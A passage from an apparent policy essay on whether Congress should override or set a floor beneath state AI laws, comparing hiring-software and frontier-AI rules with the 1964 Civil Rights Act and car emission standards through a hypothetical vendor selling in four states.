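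The differences between state laws also account for only part of what companies spend on complying with them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a software vendor spends $300,000 a year on testing and records that every state requires, and another $20,000 on each state's own forms. It would spend $380,000 in four states. One national rule of the same strictness would cost it $320,000, so the differences between the states cost only $60,000. If fifty states each had their own forms, the vendor would spend $1.3 million, $980,000 of it because of the differences. A vendor with $2 million in sales could not afford this, but a frontier developer with $500 million in revenue easily could.

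The best measurements come from the fair employment laws, for which Fitzgerald found no statistically significant loss of profit. His estimates measure the cost of having such a law at all. Differences between states probably added little to that cost, because most states had copied New York's text. AI laws vary more, so his estimates may understate what a vendor would now pay.

The Center for Progressive Reform's *Cooperative Federalism and Climate Change* observes that companies complain of a patchwork almost only when a state is stricter than federal law, and suggests that they really want weaker rules. The pattern alone does not prove this, because a company that meets a strict state's standard everywhere has no reason to complain about lax states, even if it objects only to the variety. A better test is whether the company would accept a single national rule as strict as the strictest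 state's.

### When two states' rules conflict

Conflicting state rules are more serious than added costs, because a company cannot comply with both however much it spends. Illinois and Texas come closest to a conflict in their rules on hiring software. Illinois forbids unequal effects, while Texas forbids intentional discrimination. If a vendor could equalise results only by giving some applicants extra points for their race, complying with the Illinois rule might mean breaking the Texas act.

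But since 1991 Title VII has barred employers in every state from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex. A vendor can lawfully satisfy both states by no longer scoring any applicant on a feature that the job does not need, such as distance from the warehouse. Continental Air Lines could likewise have obeyed every state's law in 1963.

Without a conflict, a company would have to argue that a state's rule burdens interstate commerce too heavily. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made that argument hard to win but still possible. The producers predicted that California's rules on confining pigs would raise their costs by 9.2 percent, mostly on farms in other states. They lost five to four, although Justice Barrett and the four dissenters thought they had plausibly described a substantial burden. Barrett voted against them because she saw no way for a judge to weigh money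 against Californians' moral objections. Six justices thought that courts could sometimes weigh a law's burdens against its benefits.

An AI company with solid figures might therefore get a hearing. Its case against a law on hiring software would be weak, because it can change a notice or switch off a feature for customers in one state. A frontier developer cannot train a separate model for each state, but the present frontier laws mainly require it to publish documents and report incidents, which costs a company of that size little. The developer would have a much stronger case against a state that ordered changes to the model itself.

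### Who lacks protection, and for how long

In 1964 the gap was the South, where no state law protected Black workers from job discrimination. Today's gap in hiring is different, because Title VII protects applicants everywhere at firms with 15 or more workers. A rejected applicant in Georgia still lacks a way to learn that software ranked her low, and an agency willing to investigate the software's unequal effects. Illinois, California, Texas, Colorado and New York City, which have laws on AI in decisions about people, contain about 29 percent of the U.S. population. Without Texas, whose act requires proof of intent, the share is about 20 percent.

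Federal threats may have kept this gap wider than it would otherwise have been. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that Virginia's lawmakers held back on AI bills because the state might lose broadband money. The Commerce Department had not yet published its list of onerous laws by then. But other states were increasingly ignoring the president's warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

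Frontier laws leave a smaller geographical gap. If California's law makes a developer more careful, people in Georgia benefit too. Their weakness is that none of the three lets a state stop the release of a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary that power, provisionally for 45 days and for a renewable 90 days after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A single federal decision makes sense because a model withdrawn in one state can still cause harm from another.

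A long wait would also do more harm with AI. A 25-year-old machinist rejected in Atlanta when New York's Act passed was 44 when Congress acted. The delay was a grave injustice to him, but the law could still help the next applicant. Bullock thinks AI may create extremely serious national security problems within ten years, and possibly within two. If he is right, Congress cannot watch the states for nineteen years before acting.

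The same urgency counts against a long ceiling. Bullock expects the risks to become harder to deny during the three years the June draft's ceiling would have lasted, and states to respond with stronger laws if Congress lets them. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told reporters that the draft would stop state lawmakers from addressing new harms "in an era of fast-moving technology", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A ceiling would be safer if Congress could update its rules quickly, but its record on AI so far gives little reason to expect that.

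### Why carmakers got a ceiling and employers did not

Car emissions suggest a different precedent. California began to set its own standards in the 1960s, and other states might have followed with different ones. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting emission standards for new cars, with an exception for California. Elliott, Ackerman and Millian argued in the 1980s that the car and soft coal industries had sought uniform federal standards to escape inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws.

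DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, call this "defensive preemption". They argue that strict state laws can lead both companies and environmental groups to seek a federal law, companies because they want one rule and environmental groups because they want to bind the states that have done nothing. Congress may then pass a law that neither side could have won alone. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a progressive legal group, concludes more bluntly that "industry is better motivated by fear than science".

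Employers had opposed fair employment laws for twenty years, but the 1964 Act set no ceiling on what states could require. Employers probably had less reason to seek one than carmakers did. State commissions rarely held formal hearings, so the laws posed little threat, and most of the laws were alike. A company could also follow different hiring practices at different plants, as General Motors did in Michigan and Georgia, whereas designing a separate car for each state would have been expensive.

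Congress also had political reasons not to set a ceiling. The bill needed the votes of northern members whose states had commissions to protect. Its southern opponents had long defended states' rights, so they could hardly ask Congress to strike down New York's law. Employers did get a federal agency that could neither issue orders nor sue them, which they may have valued more than a ceiling.

*A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* (Johnston 2014) offers a competing explanation of federal minimums. It argues that industrial states that already wanted clean air supported national standards partly to stop cleaner, less developed states from attracting their factories with laxer rules. The minimum required little change from this majority of states, which would have regulated anyway and remained free to go further. The situation in 1964 was partly similar, since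 about half the states, including most of the largest, already had a fair employment law. The motive fits less well, because Northern employers had warned that industry would move south but did not campaign for a federal law to prevent it.

Regulating frontier AI looks more like regulating cars than regulating employment, because three states regulate a product that companies sell nationwide and the companies' allies want one rule. The bargain that DeShazo and Freeman describe resembles the one that Obernolte and Trahan struck. Stan reports that the Senate negotiators' draft likewise combines a federal duty of care for AI companies with an override of state laws. The failed 2025 moratorium offered no federal rule in return.

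The parallel is imperfect because AI companies do not all want a broad federal ceiling on state rules. Jung notes that Anthropic asked Congress to resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states. A shared interest in a federal law also does not guarantee that Congress will pass one. In 2007 DeShazo and Freeman expected climate legislation with tradable emission permits soon, but Congress has still not passed it. Johnston blames the short-term costs it would have imposed on most states. Rules for frontier AI would fall on a few companies in a few states, so such costs should be a smaller obstacle.

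### One software vendor in four states

Suppose a vendor in Atlanta sells hiring software to warehouses in Illinois, Colorado, Texas and Georgia. The software gives extra points to applicants who live near the warehouse, which lowers Black applicants' scores at warehouses in mostly white neighbourhoods.

None of the current bills in Congress is mainly about hiring, so suppose also that Congress passes an AI hiring act. It would require vendors to test their software every year for unequal results and give the findings to their customers, and it would require employers to tell applicants that they use the software. The table compares the AI rules in force under four arrangements from January 2027. Title VII applies in all of them.

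| Federal arrangement | Illinois | Colorado | Texas | Georgia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No federal AI act | No discriminatory effects, notice to workers | Vendor documents, notice, explanation of rejections | No intentional discrimination | None |
| Ceiling | Federal test and notice only | Federal test and notice only | Federal test and notice only | Federal test and notice |
| Floor | Federal duties plus Illinois's | Federal duties plus Colorado's | Federal duties plus Texas's | Federal duties |
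| Floor with deferral | Same duties, state acts first | Same duties, state acts first | Same duties, state acts first on intent | Same duties, federal agency acts at once |

Without a federal act, the vendor's Illinois customers would ask it to remove the distance points, because their own liability depends on results. The vendor could keep the points for customers in Texas and Georgia. It might use Colorado's paperwork everywhere, since copying a document takes almost no work, but it has less reason to remove a feature that customers elsewhere like.

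A ceiling would let the vendor sell the same product in all four states, distance points included. Employers in Georgia would see the product's unequal results for the first time. Applicants in Illinois would lose the AI law's specific ban, and those in Colorado would lose their right to an explanation. Both states' general discrimination laws would survive if Congress exempted them.

Under a federal floor, the Georgia employer would get the same test results and nobody would lose a state protection. The vendor would have to meet the federal duties and those of three states. It could sell a single version if it removed the distance points, tested the software every year and gave everyone the documents Colorado requires.

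Deferring to states would create a problem the 1964 Congress did not face. An applicant in Illinois would have to give the state 60 days to act, while one in Georgia could go straight to the federal agency, even if both complained about the same software. In Colorado the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation, so the federal waiting period could end before the state could act. Congress could avoid this by deferring to states only on the employer's conduct and letting federal investigators examine the vendor's software immediately.

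### Who decides which law is stronger

Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. That standard would be hard to apply to the vendor. The explanation Colorado requires helps an applicant whose record contains a mistake, while the hypothetical federal test helps an applicant whom the software scores low because of where she lives, so neither law is more protective for both. If Congress didn't say who decides which law is more protective, the vendor could refuse to write explanations, and a federal judge would have to decide when the state sued.

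Congress divided power differently for cars. Environmental Protection Network's *Potential Preemption Under EPCA* (2020) explains that California determines whether its standards, taken together, are at least as protective as the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency must then waive the ban on state standards unless one of a few grounds for refusal applies. This keeps judges from comparing individual clauses, but the state still needs federal permission. The agency withdrew California's waiver for greenhouse gas standards in 2019 and restored it in 2022, and Congress revoked several other waivers in 2025.

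A vague federal limit on state law can cause trouble even for a state that has federal permission to regulate. A 1975 federal law bars states from adopting rules "related to fuel economy standards". Cars that burn less fuel emit less carbon dioxide, so the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, argued in *EPCA Preemption* that this law overrode California's carbon dioxide limits. A federal judge in Vermont had rejected that reading in 2007, reasoning that Congress could not have meant to override standards that another federal agency had approved.

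A rule like section 708 of the Civil Rights Act, which overrides only state laws that contradict the federal one, requires no such ranking. Colorado's explanation and the federal test would both stand, since the vendor and its customers can provide both. The duties could still accumulate as more states acted. Congress could limit this burden by requiring every state to accept the same test report and vendor documents, while letting each state decide what an employer must do about the results. The EEOC and the state agencies reached a similar agreement over employer reports in the 1960s.
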